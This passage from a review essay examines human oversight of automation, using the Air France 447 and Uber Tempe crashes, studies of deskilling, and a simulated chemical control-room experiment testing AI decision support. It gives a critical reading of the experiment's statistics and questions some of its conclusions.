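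*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) compared factors that make a takeover succeed or fail. Participants in a simulated shore control centre had to take over a virtual version of a real autonomous ferry, the milliAmpere2, to avoid collisions. The time available affected their performance most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether they received a warning beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available, and experience had no significant effect.

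A simulator session cannot reproduce months of uneventful shifts, so its results are weak evidence against Bainbridge's worry about vigilance. They do fit her point that operators need time to build a mental picture of what the system is doing. Giving operators an earlier warning therefore seems more useful than giving them a more interesting screen.

### Air France 447: a handover to a surprised crew

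On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight almost second by second using data from flight recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit with the autopilot flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

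| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display works again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. |
| 44 seconds | The nose is lower and the roll is under control. |
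| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying co-pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The warning soon stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying co-pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning returns. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

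In *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, Ramos and colleagues cite this crash as a failure to integrate people and automation, and list complacency and reduced vigilance among the reasons for such failures. The BEA gives neither as a cause. In the minutes beforehand, the co-pilots had discussed the turbulence ahead, turned to avoid weather and reduced speed. The flying co-pilot took the controls at once. The second half of Bainbridge's argument fits the crew much better than the first, because they were awake and busy but could not fly the aircraft by hand at that height and diagnose the fault at the same time.

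The aircraft's design made the problem harder for the pilots to diagnose. No display clearly indicated that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, and none showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The software also treated its measurements of that angle as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall and came back when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the aircraft, may also have led them to believe their actions were correct.

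Air France and the regulators had left the crew poorly prepared. The co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but nobody had trained them to do so, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. In the previous six months, the flying co-pilot had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand mainly around take-off and landing, as long-haul pilots usually do, he had at most a few hours of manual practice in that time. Air France and EASA also knew about the icing problem. Air France had replaced the probes on the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off, and EASA had decided not to make the change compulsory.

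The pilots made serious mistakes of their own. The flying co-pilot's inputs caused the climb that led to the stall, and neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or used the procedure for lost airspeed. At one point the other co-pilot took control and the first took it back almost immediately, neither announcing it. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the handover from the autopilot did not make the crash inevitable. But the BEA also found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the lost-airspeed procedure, which suggests that the problem went beyond two unusually bad pilots.

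The most important finding for a designer is that the aircraft's safety plan assumed a crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the problem, which would lead them to the right procedure. On flight 447, the crew lost control of the flight path at the start, which kept them from understanding anything else, so they could not work out which procedure they needed. The operator at the tank also depends on an early diagnosis.

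### Tempe: a safety driver as the last defence

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, and Uber expected her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and intervene in an emergency.

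NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigators, includes this sequence from the car's data and cameras:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
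| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 seconds | She is partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 seconds | Steering around her is no longer possible. The software suppresses emergency action for one second and gives no alert. |
| About 1 second | The driver looks back at the road. |
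| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounds and the system starts to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver steers, at 39 miles an hour. |

The driver got her first alert about 0.8 seconds after she had looked up. There was no useful handover. The company had given her the job of noticing what the machine missed, but did not tell her when it was missing something.

The software had several faults. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left. Stopping from 43 miles an hour at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 27 metres (v²/2a, with v at 19.3 metres per second), even if the brakes had reached full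 force instantly. The system was not designed to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second suppression to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, and both decisions left more to the driver. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber then cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

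The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and was visually distracted by it throughout. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, on its second loop of an established route, so the half-hour limit on vigilance does not excuse her.

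But the investigators also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This division of responsibility is fair because the driver chose to look at her phone, but the company built a system in which such a predictable lapse by one person could be fatal.

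Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber already knew the details of the crash, so this result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different case. It does show that better monitoring was not the only way to save her, since a car that braked by itself would have done so whether or not the driver was looking.

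### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Accident investigations cover occasions when people failed, so they can't show how often monitors succeed or how many crashes the automation prevents. Experiments give a better idea of the trade-off. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and ranked designs by their degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of one function or takes on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data.

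As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The damage was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For the tank, this favours a program that ranks possible causes over one that recommends opening the backup valve. Endsley and Kaber's experiment fits this pattern less well, because people's awareness was better when the computer chose the action and their recovery was worse when it carried the action out. Designers can look for problems at the point where automation starts choosing actions, but they should not assume that a system is safe because it only analyses information.

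In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the effect did not appear when licensed operators worked in realistic simulations of a nuclear control room, and they questioned whether it exists in real work. There are good reasons to expect a difference from the earlier experiments, most of which used simplified tasks that participants had only recently learned. Nuclear operators have years of training and work in crews with written procedures, and their other displays still show the state of the plant when one automatic function fails.

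Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear work was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation it used, its measure of situation awareness and its lack of a measure of routine performance. They also noted that the study might have been too small to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported it.

The objection about size matters a great deal because licensed crews are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so a study of this kind can easily miss a moderate effect. But a large effect in students is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a trained crew. The two findings are compatible if training, procedures and colleagues limit the drop in performance when automation fails. In that case, the trade-off is a real risk whose size depends on the workplace, and a plant cannot determine it from a degree-of-automation scale. Its engineers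 would have to switch off the automation in a simulator without warning and observe what their own operators do.

That test would still miss part of Bainbridge's argument if the operators had learned their work before the automation arrived, because it would measure them while they still had their old skills.

### Losing the skill

Measuring skill loss is difficult because few workplaces record how well people performed before a machine started helping them. Colonoscopy is an exception. A doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can analyse the video in real time and draw a box around anything suspicious.

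In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such systems at the end of 2021. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations without AI | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
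|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patient differences such as age and sex. Once the centres had AI, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors could not choose the easier cases to do without AI. This makes the result more convincing than an ordinary comparison of cases with and without AI.

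It is still an observational study, and other things changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had been using AI. He also doubted that three months was long enough for specialists to lose skills they had built up over a career.

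His objection is strengthened by the study's finding that, in the later period, even examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something besides lost skill was probably lowering the rates in those months. It could have been the workload, or a change in the patients that the adjustment did not capture.

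The doctors may also have changed their habits without losing any ability. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen might search less thoroughly on a day without it, but recover within a week if the AI were removed. The study cannot distinguish this from a lasting loss. The two are equally bad for a patient seen that day, but a reminder to search might correct a habit, while a lost skill needs retraining. The study is too weak to establish that AI made the doctors less skilled, but it gives good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI.

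Some of pilots' skills fade more than others when they rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Those who let their minds wander from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

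Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to suffer, and Haslbeck and Hoermann found that hand-flying can. In their study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach and landing by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours did. This matters for flight 447, where even the least experienced pilot had nearly 3,000 hours. Casner's study, with only 16 pilots, was too small to rule out such a loss.

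If hand-flying skill depends mainly on recent practice, regular hand-flying should maintain it and may restore it in pilots who have let it slip. Studies that compare pilots with more and less practice cannot prove that it restores lost skill. Pilots also need to practise handling emergencies they don't expect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots emergencies that they had practised many times. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented in the familiar way, but much less consistently when it was unexpected. They had learned the response but had little practice in recognising when to use it.

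Training can address this. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots varied, unpredictable exercises and another group similar problems in a predictable form. The first group later handled a new, surprising problem better. The groups were small and the test was in a simulator, but the result fits what happened in the Air France 447 crash. The BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

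Bainbridge's short period of manual control in each shift would maintain the tank operator's feel for the valve and some knowledge of how the pressure responds. It would not teach the operator to recognise a failing nitrogen supply, because the supply would nearly always be working. Learning to do so requires a simulator and an instructor who doesn't announce the fault in advance.

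## What did AI support do for operators in a simulated control room?

A single fault can set off dozens of alarms. If the nitrogen supply to the tank fails, the pressure drops. That may disturb the pump, then the heater it feeds, then the reactor, each of which has its own alarms. This can cause an alarm flood, in which the list of alarms grows faster than anyone can read it, even though one alarm may indicate the cause of the rest.

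The usual benchmark for alarm rates comes from Publication 191, an alarm guide by EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants. In steady operation, EEMUA considers one alarm every five minutes manageable and more than one a minute very likely unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator abandon the alarm system. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as starting at about ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The alarm-diagnosis program in Ramos and colleagues' review used a threshold ten times as high.

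These limits are low because handling an alarm can easily take a minute. The operator has to read it, work out what it means, decide whether it matters and perhaps act.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the standard example. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the plant. The operators kept one unit running, but a valve in it had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering a column it could not leave and eventually overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and the damage came to about £48 million.

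Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and reported that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and a half seconds. Most of the plant's alarms were high priority, so operators could learn little from an alarm's priority. No screen gave them an overview of how much liquid was entering and leaving the unit. The flood of alarms was only part of the cause, since the column had been filling for hours before it. But when the alarms were coming fastest, nobody could have used them to find a stuck valve.

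A plant can respond to this problem by ranking its alarms so that the important ones stand out, making the written procedures quicker to find, or adding a program that works out the cause and recommends what to do. The CISC network compared all three in its simulated formaldehyde plant.

### Four groups and three faults

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe the set-up. Ninety-two people took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. Their average age was 25. The researchers trained them on the day and divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the group before:

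| Group | Alarm prioritisation | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Every participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, with a break and a questionnaire after each. Three screens showed an overview of the plant, a diagram of one section at a time, and a support panel with the alarm list. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded signals such as pulse.

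In the first scenario, the automatic pressure controller on the tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to slow the pressure drop. Neither scenario produced a flood.

In the third scenario, the temperature control failed in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's output, and the obvious remedy of adjusting the cooling water did not work. The participant called a supervisor, who said that only a worker out in the plant could repair the fault. The participant then had to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute, when the researchers assumed the repair would be complete. The scenario produced fifteen or more alarms, which meets the industry's definition of an alarm flood if most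 of them came within ten minutes, but it was much milder than the flood at Milford Haven.

Everyone who received AI advice also had alarm prioritisation and on-screen procedures. The experiment can therefore estimate what AI adds to a control room that already has both, but not what it would do in a room with paper procedures and unranked alarms.

### How the AI chose its advice

The AI had two main parts. An influence diagram identified the fault and chose the step to recommend, and a second program calculated the exact setting for a valve or cooler when the step required one.

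An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions and values added. Some of its nodes represent things the operator cannot be sure of, such as whether a valve has failed. Others represent actions the operator could take, or how good or bad each outcome would be. The researchers built their diagram from expert knowledge, including the plant's physical equations. It was dynamic, meaning that it repeated the network for a series of moments in time, so it could predict a fault's effects a limited number of steps ahead and warn the operator before the alarm sounded.

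To choose an action, the program calculates the expected utility of each one. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, give the formula:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h is a possible fault, and e is the evidence so far. P(h | e) is the probability of the fault given that evidence, and U(a, h) is the value of taking the action if h is the actual fault. For each action, the program multiplies these two numbers for every possible fault and adds up the results. It then recommends the action with the highest total.

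An invented example shows the arithmetic. The tank's pressure reading is falling, and the program gives a probability of 0.7 to a fault in the nitrogen valve and 0.3 to a fault in the pressure sensor, in which case the tank is fine. The designers have assigned these values on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Action | If the valve has failed | If the sensor has failed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
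| Switch to the backup | 90 | 60 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 |
| Wait | 10 | 100 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 |

The program recommends the backup. Waiting would be better if the sensor had failed, but the loss from waiting with a broken valve is large enough to outweigh that advantage. The program would recommend the backup whenever the probability of a valve fault was above one in three, the point at which the two totals are equal.

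New evidence can reverse the advice. Suppose that a second pressure gauge reads normal, and that this happens in 10% of valve faults and 80% of sensor faults. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a valve fault falls to 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.23. Switching is now worth about 67 and waiting about 80, so the program recommends waiting.

An operator may disagree with the recommendation because they know something about the gauges that changes the probabilities, or because they think the designers got the values wrong, for instance by treating a needless switch to the backup as nearly harmless. More sensors can help with the probabilities, but the values remain a judgement the designers made before the fault occurred.

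The part that calculated settings used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries a setting in the simulator, observes the effect on the plant, and receives a score. The score was the negative of the distance between the process and its target, so the program learned to bring the pressure or temperature back as quickly as it could. The researchers trained a separate program for each kind of fault, and the influence diagram chose which one to use.

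The system also checked the learned program's setting against the influence diagram, which can give a setting only as a range, such as 40% to 50% open. If the program suggested 47%, the operator saw that figure. If it suggested 70%, the operator saw only the range. This is a sensible precaution against a learned program that behaves strangely, but it is much weaker against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram both supplies the range and selects the program. If the diagram misdiagnosed a sensor fault as a valve fault, the program's setting could fall within the range and still be for the wrong problem.

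Participants saw the result in a suggestion box on the support panel. The box showed the cause of the fault and a shortened procedure adapted to the plant's current state. An acknowledge button blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants could accept or ignore the advice, and they carried out every action by hand.

This places the system at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends one option. The operator could not tell the program that its diagnosis was wrong or that a valve was stuck, although the program did respond to the operator's actions on the plant. The experiment therefore tested one-way advice, not the two-way collaboration that Schleiger and colleagues or EASA have in mind.

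### Faster recovery from simple faults

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the simulator's records for 87 of the 92 participants. They compared each group with the next, so the effect of AI advice is the difference between group 3 and group 4, which had 21 people each. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

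| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 (flood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first manual action | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time to recover the pressure | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI (p < 0.001) | Fewer with AI (p = 0.008) | No significant difference (p = 0.386) |
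| Consequences for the plant | No difference (p = 1) | Better with AI (p = 0.004) | No significant difference (p = 0.276) |
| Error rate | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 0.176) |

The gains in speed are the experiment's most convincing result. They appear in both of the simpler scenarios and are too large to plausibly be due to chance. They also make sense, since participants with AI advice did not have to search for the right procedure among those for every alarm in that section of the plant. In the first scenario, participants with AI opened fewer procedures. In the second, they also set the pump's power closer to the level the procedure prescribed.

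Part of the gain must come from hearing about the fault sooner. Amazu and colleagues measured time from the start of the fault, and the AI could announce it before the first alarm. An operator who gets an earlier warning will react earlier, even if the rest of the advice is useless. A fifth group with an early alarm but no diagnosis would have shown how much the recommendations contributed. A plant would benefit from knowing this before buying an AI system, because an early alarm is cheaper and easier to verify.

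Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with AI in both simpler scenarios. But they graded performance by recovery time, so this is not separate evidence. They counted the fastest quarter of participants as optimal, the next quarter as good, and everyone else as poor.

Faster recovery did not mean fewer failures. In the first scenario, almost everyone succeeded with or without AI support, so there were few failures to prevent. In the second, AI support made the consequences less severe on a scale that Amazu and colleagues ranked from a safe plant, to air leaking into the tank, to a shutdown or an implosion. This is a safety benefit because air mixed with methanol vapour can burn. But the error rate, which was based on whether participants recovered the pressure and avoided a shutdown, did not change significantly.

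### Little help in the flood

In the third scenario, the AI did not significantly change the error rate or what happened to the plant. The only significant effect was that people with AI acknowledged more alarms, meaning they pressed a button to confirm they had seen them.

The AI advice may even have done harm during the flood. For that scenario, Amazu and colleagues measured survival time, which is how long the participant kept the reactor under control, instead of response time. Their summary of the results lists survival time as shorter with AI, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) and, with 21 people in each group, could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the AI helped a little and the study was too small to detect it.

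The type of advice may explain the poor result. To fix the tank in the first scenario, a participant needs one good setting for the nitrogen valve. For the overheating reactor, Abbas and colleagues report that the learned program kept raising and lowering its recommended setting because the process needed constant, abrupt corrections. A computer can easily follow these changes, but a person has to read each new number, enter it, and return to the alarm list before the number changes again. Within the AI group, participants strayed further from the recommended settings in the alarm flood, took longer to act, and reported a higher workload.

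This looks like a mismatch between the task and the operator's role. The program worked out the right setting for the cooler, and the operator merely passed it on. Abbas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest either letting the program act by itself in such cases or leaving the whole problem to the operator. In their tests, the program did well when it controlled the process alone, but only on the faults they had trained it on.

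Alarm prioritisation seemed to do better. In the flood, group 2 had a significantly lower error rate than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Amazu and colleagues at one point describe the longer times as a drawback of prioritisation, which appears to be a mistake, since longer times are better in this scenario. The plant produced about the same number of alarms for both groups, so any benefit must have come from how the alarms reached the participants.

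Moving the procedures from paper to a screen had mixed effects. In the first scenario, people using the screen made their final adjustment sooner. In the second, fewer of them performed poorly, but fewer also performed optimally. During the alarm flood, group 3 acknowledged fewer alarms than group 2, and the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

The obvious conclusion is that a plant should rank its alarms before it buys an AI, and Amazu and colleagues come close to saying so. They point out that prioritised alarms with paper procedures gave the highest chance of success in the hardest scenario. Yet the evidence for this is thinner than it seems. They estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the flood:

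| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Group 2 did best and the AI group came third in the Bayesian network analysis, but the AI group came first in the logistic regression. The results probably differ because the regression represents the groups by one number, from 1 to 4, with a single coefficient. Its estimates therefore tend to rise or fall steadily from one group to the next, so it can hardly show a peak at group 2 even if there was one. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction and is probably the better guide here.

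But the Bayesian network's estimates are puzzling, because groups 3 and 4 also had prioritised alarms. If prioritisation raised the chance of success from 0.22 to 0.52, they should have had most of that benefit too. Reading procedures on a screen may have cancelled it, perhaps because the procedures took up attention and space on the support panel. It is at least as likely that group 2 was lucky. By the network's estimates, about five of the 22 people in group 1 succeeded and about twelve of the 23 in group 2, so a different outcome for one or two people could have made the difference non-significant.

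The number of tests adds to this doubt. Amazu and colleagues' tables contain 96 comparisons between groups. Even if none of the support had any effect, we would expect about five of them to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 96, or about 0.0005. The AI's effects on reaction and recovery times in the simpler scenarios meet this stricter threshold, but the effect of prioritisation on errors in the flood is far from meeting it. The correction is strict, especially when many of the measures overlap, but it ranks the two findings correctly. The AI's gains in speed are solid, while the advantage of prioritisation in a flood is a promising result that someone should try to repeat.

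### Did awareness rise or fall?

Abbas and colleagues examined whether faster operators also understand the plant better. They compared people who had AI advice with people who had the same screens without it, using questionnaires, eye tracking, body signals and the simulator's records. They report 47 participants in total but groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

In their abstract, they claim that the AI reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness. In their results, workload is also lower with AI, but so is awareness. In the introduction, they warn that AI may reduce awareness and encourage people to rely on it too much. An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), contains the same contradiction. Awareness with AI is lower in its discussion but higher in its conclusion,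 about a page later.

If AI advice lowers workload and raises awareness, it avoids the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found across earlier experiments. If it lowers both workload and awareness, the AI group may have been fast because they followed instructions, and they might struggle without them.

One of the two measures of awareness was a questionnaire called SART, short for Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Participants rate ten aspects of the situation and of their own state, which fall into three sums:

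- demand on attention: how unstable, variable and complex the situation was;
- supply of attention: how alert they were, how much capacity they had to spare, how well they concentrated and how they divided their attention;
- understanding: how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation seemed.

The usual formula, which R. M. Taylor introduced in 1990, is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

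A demanding situation lowers the score, while spare attention and good understanding raise it. But the equation that Abbas and colleagues print is:

SART understanding = SART demand − SART supply

This leaves out the ratings of understanding and reverses the other two. A demanding situation now raises the score and spare attention lowers it.

The two versions can rank the same people in opposite orders. Take one participant without AI who reports a demand of 15, a supply of 16 and an understanding of 12, and another with AI who understands the plant equally well but finds the work easier, with a demand of 9 and a supply of 18. (The numbers are invented.)

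| | Usual formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 − (15 − 16) = 13 | 15 − 16 = −1 |
| With AI | 12 − (9 − 18) = 21 | 9 − 18 = −9 |

The usual formula gives the participant with AI a higher awareness score, but the printed one gives them a lower score. If Abbas and colleagues used the printed formula, the fall in the index with AI would mostly mean that people found the task less demanding, which the workload scores already show. The claim in the abstract could then be right, and the description in the results would be wrong because it overlooks that the scale is reversed.

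The printed equation may also be a mistake in the write-up. The 2025 analysis included the SART index among its predictors of failure, and people with higher scores were much less likely to fail. This fits an index in which a high score means good awareness. If the index had been demand minus supply, a high score would have meant an overloaded participant, who should fail more often. This suggests that the researchers calculated the index in the usual direction, at least by 2025. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, and someone who has just watched the reactor overheat is likely to rate themselves poorly on any scale.

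This is a general weakness of SART, because it measures how aware people feel, and people who have missed something important do not know they missed it.

The second measure avoids some of this because participants were asked aloud, while they worked, about what they were monitoring and planning. These scores were also lower with AI. According to *Experiment data*, Amazu and colleagues asked the questions at set times, mainly in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, except in the AI group, where they asked them immediately after certain actions. Someone who has just followed an instruction to open a valve may find it easy to say what they are doing, or may resent the interruption and answer badly. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the timing of the questions.

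Eye tracking showed that, around the critical alarm, people with AI support looked more at the suggestion box and less at the written procedures. Their gaze stayed longer in one place and moved in smaller steps, and their pupils were narrower, which often goes with lower mental effort. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this group may have been more focused, or may have found the task less demanding or less engaging. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and eye movements alone cannot show which is right.

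So the experiment does not establish whether AI advice raised or lowered awareness. The abstract's claim that it raised awareness has less support, because Abbas and colleagues interpret both measures as evidence against it. But the evidence for lower awareness comes from an index with a doubtful formula and from questions asked at different times. A better test would freeze the simulator at the same moment for everyone, blank the screens, and ask for facts that the researchers can check, such as whether the pressure is rising and which nitrogen supply is in use.

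The evidence on workload is better. The AI group's workload was lower on average across the three scenarios, but Abbas and colleagues found that it rose in the flood. The AI seems to have reduced effort mostly when operators had capacity to spare.

The two versions of the paper also differ on overall performance. The earlier version reports better performance without AI, while the published version reports better performance with it. The 2025 analysis supports the published version, at least for the simpler scenarios.

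### Would the results hold in a real control room?

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants, all students with limited knowledge of control rooms, and tested them on only one simulated plant. The students' inexperience could bias the results in either direction. Novices have more to gain from being told what to do, so experienced operators might benefit less. But experts need less time to check a recommendation and might be better at using it during an alarm flood.

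Experts might use the AI differently, but the evidence is slight. In the group with AI, Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the written procedures, while the least familiar followed the AI and ignored the procedures. They compared six participants in detail. One, who rated their familiarity with the industry at 4 out of 5, relied on the procedures and failed, yet afterwards gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suspect that this person believed the AI would have helped them do better. Six people are far too few to generalise from, but a plant that gives such a system to experienced staff should check whether they look at it.

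The sessions were also short, and participants had trained that morning and knew that something was about to go wrong, so they were neither bored nor out of practice. The experiment therefore did not test Bainbridge's worry that operators lose their skills over years of watching. Operators in a plant could gain the same speed in the first month and still be worse at diagnosing faults without AI support by the fifth year.

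The most serious limitation is that the AI was always right. The researchers chose the faults in advance and trained the learned programs on them, and Abbas and colleagues treat the recommended settings as ideal for the experiment. They measured errors by how far participants departed from the AI's advice, so the measure can't distinguish a participant who ignores a recommendation for a good reason from one who is careless.

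Because the AI's suggestions were always correct, the best strategy was to follow them without thinking. Participants never received a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether they would reject one. The AI group's fast reactions are equally compatible with careful checking and no checking. Real systems will sometimes give wrong advice, and other experiments study whether people follow it. Researchers have also used the same simulator records to predict which participants would fail, but a model trained on people who received only correct advice may not work when the advice is sometimes wrong.

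A harder test could be based on Milford Haven, where the refinery's control system showed a shut valve as open. An influence diagram that received only that signal would have started from the wrong valve position, and might have recommended a reasonable response to a problem the refinery did not have. Researchers could reproduce this quite easily in the CISC simulator by sending the AI a false valve position in one scenario without telling the participants. Comparing groups 3 and 4 again would show whether participants with AI advice took longer to find the stuck valve than those without it.

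## When do a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two?

The control-room experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who did not. It could show that the advice helped them, but not that a person with the AI did better than the AI alone. To find that out, researchers would also have to test the AI by itself on the same faults.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, in which the pair merely beats the person alone. If H is the person's performance, A the AI's and T the pair's, then:

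- augmentation means T > H;
- complementarity means T > max(H, A).

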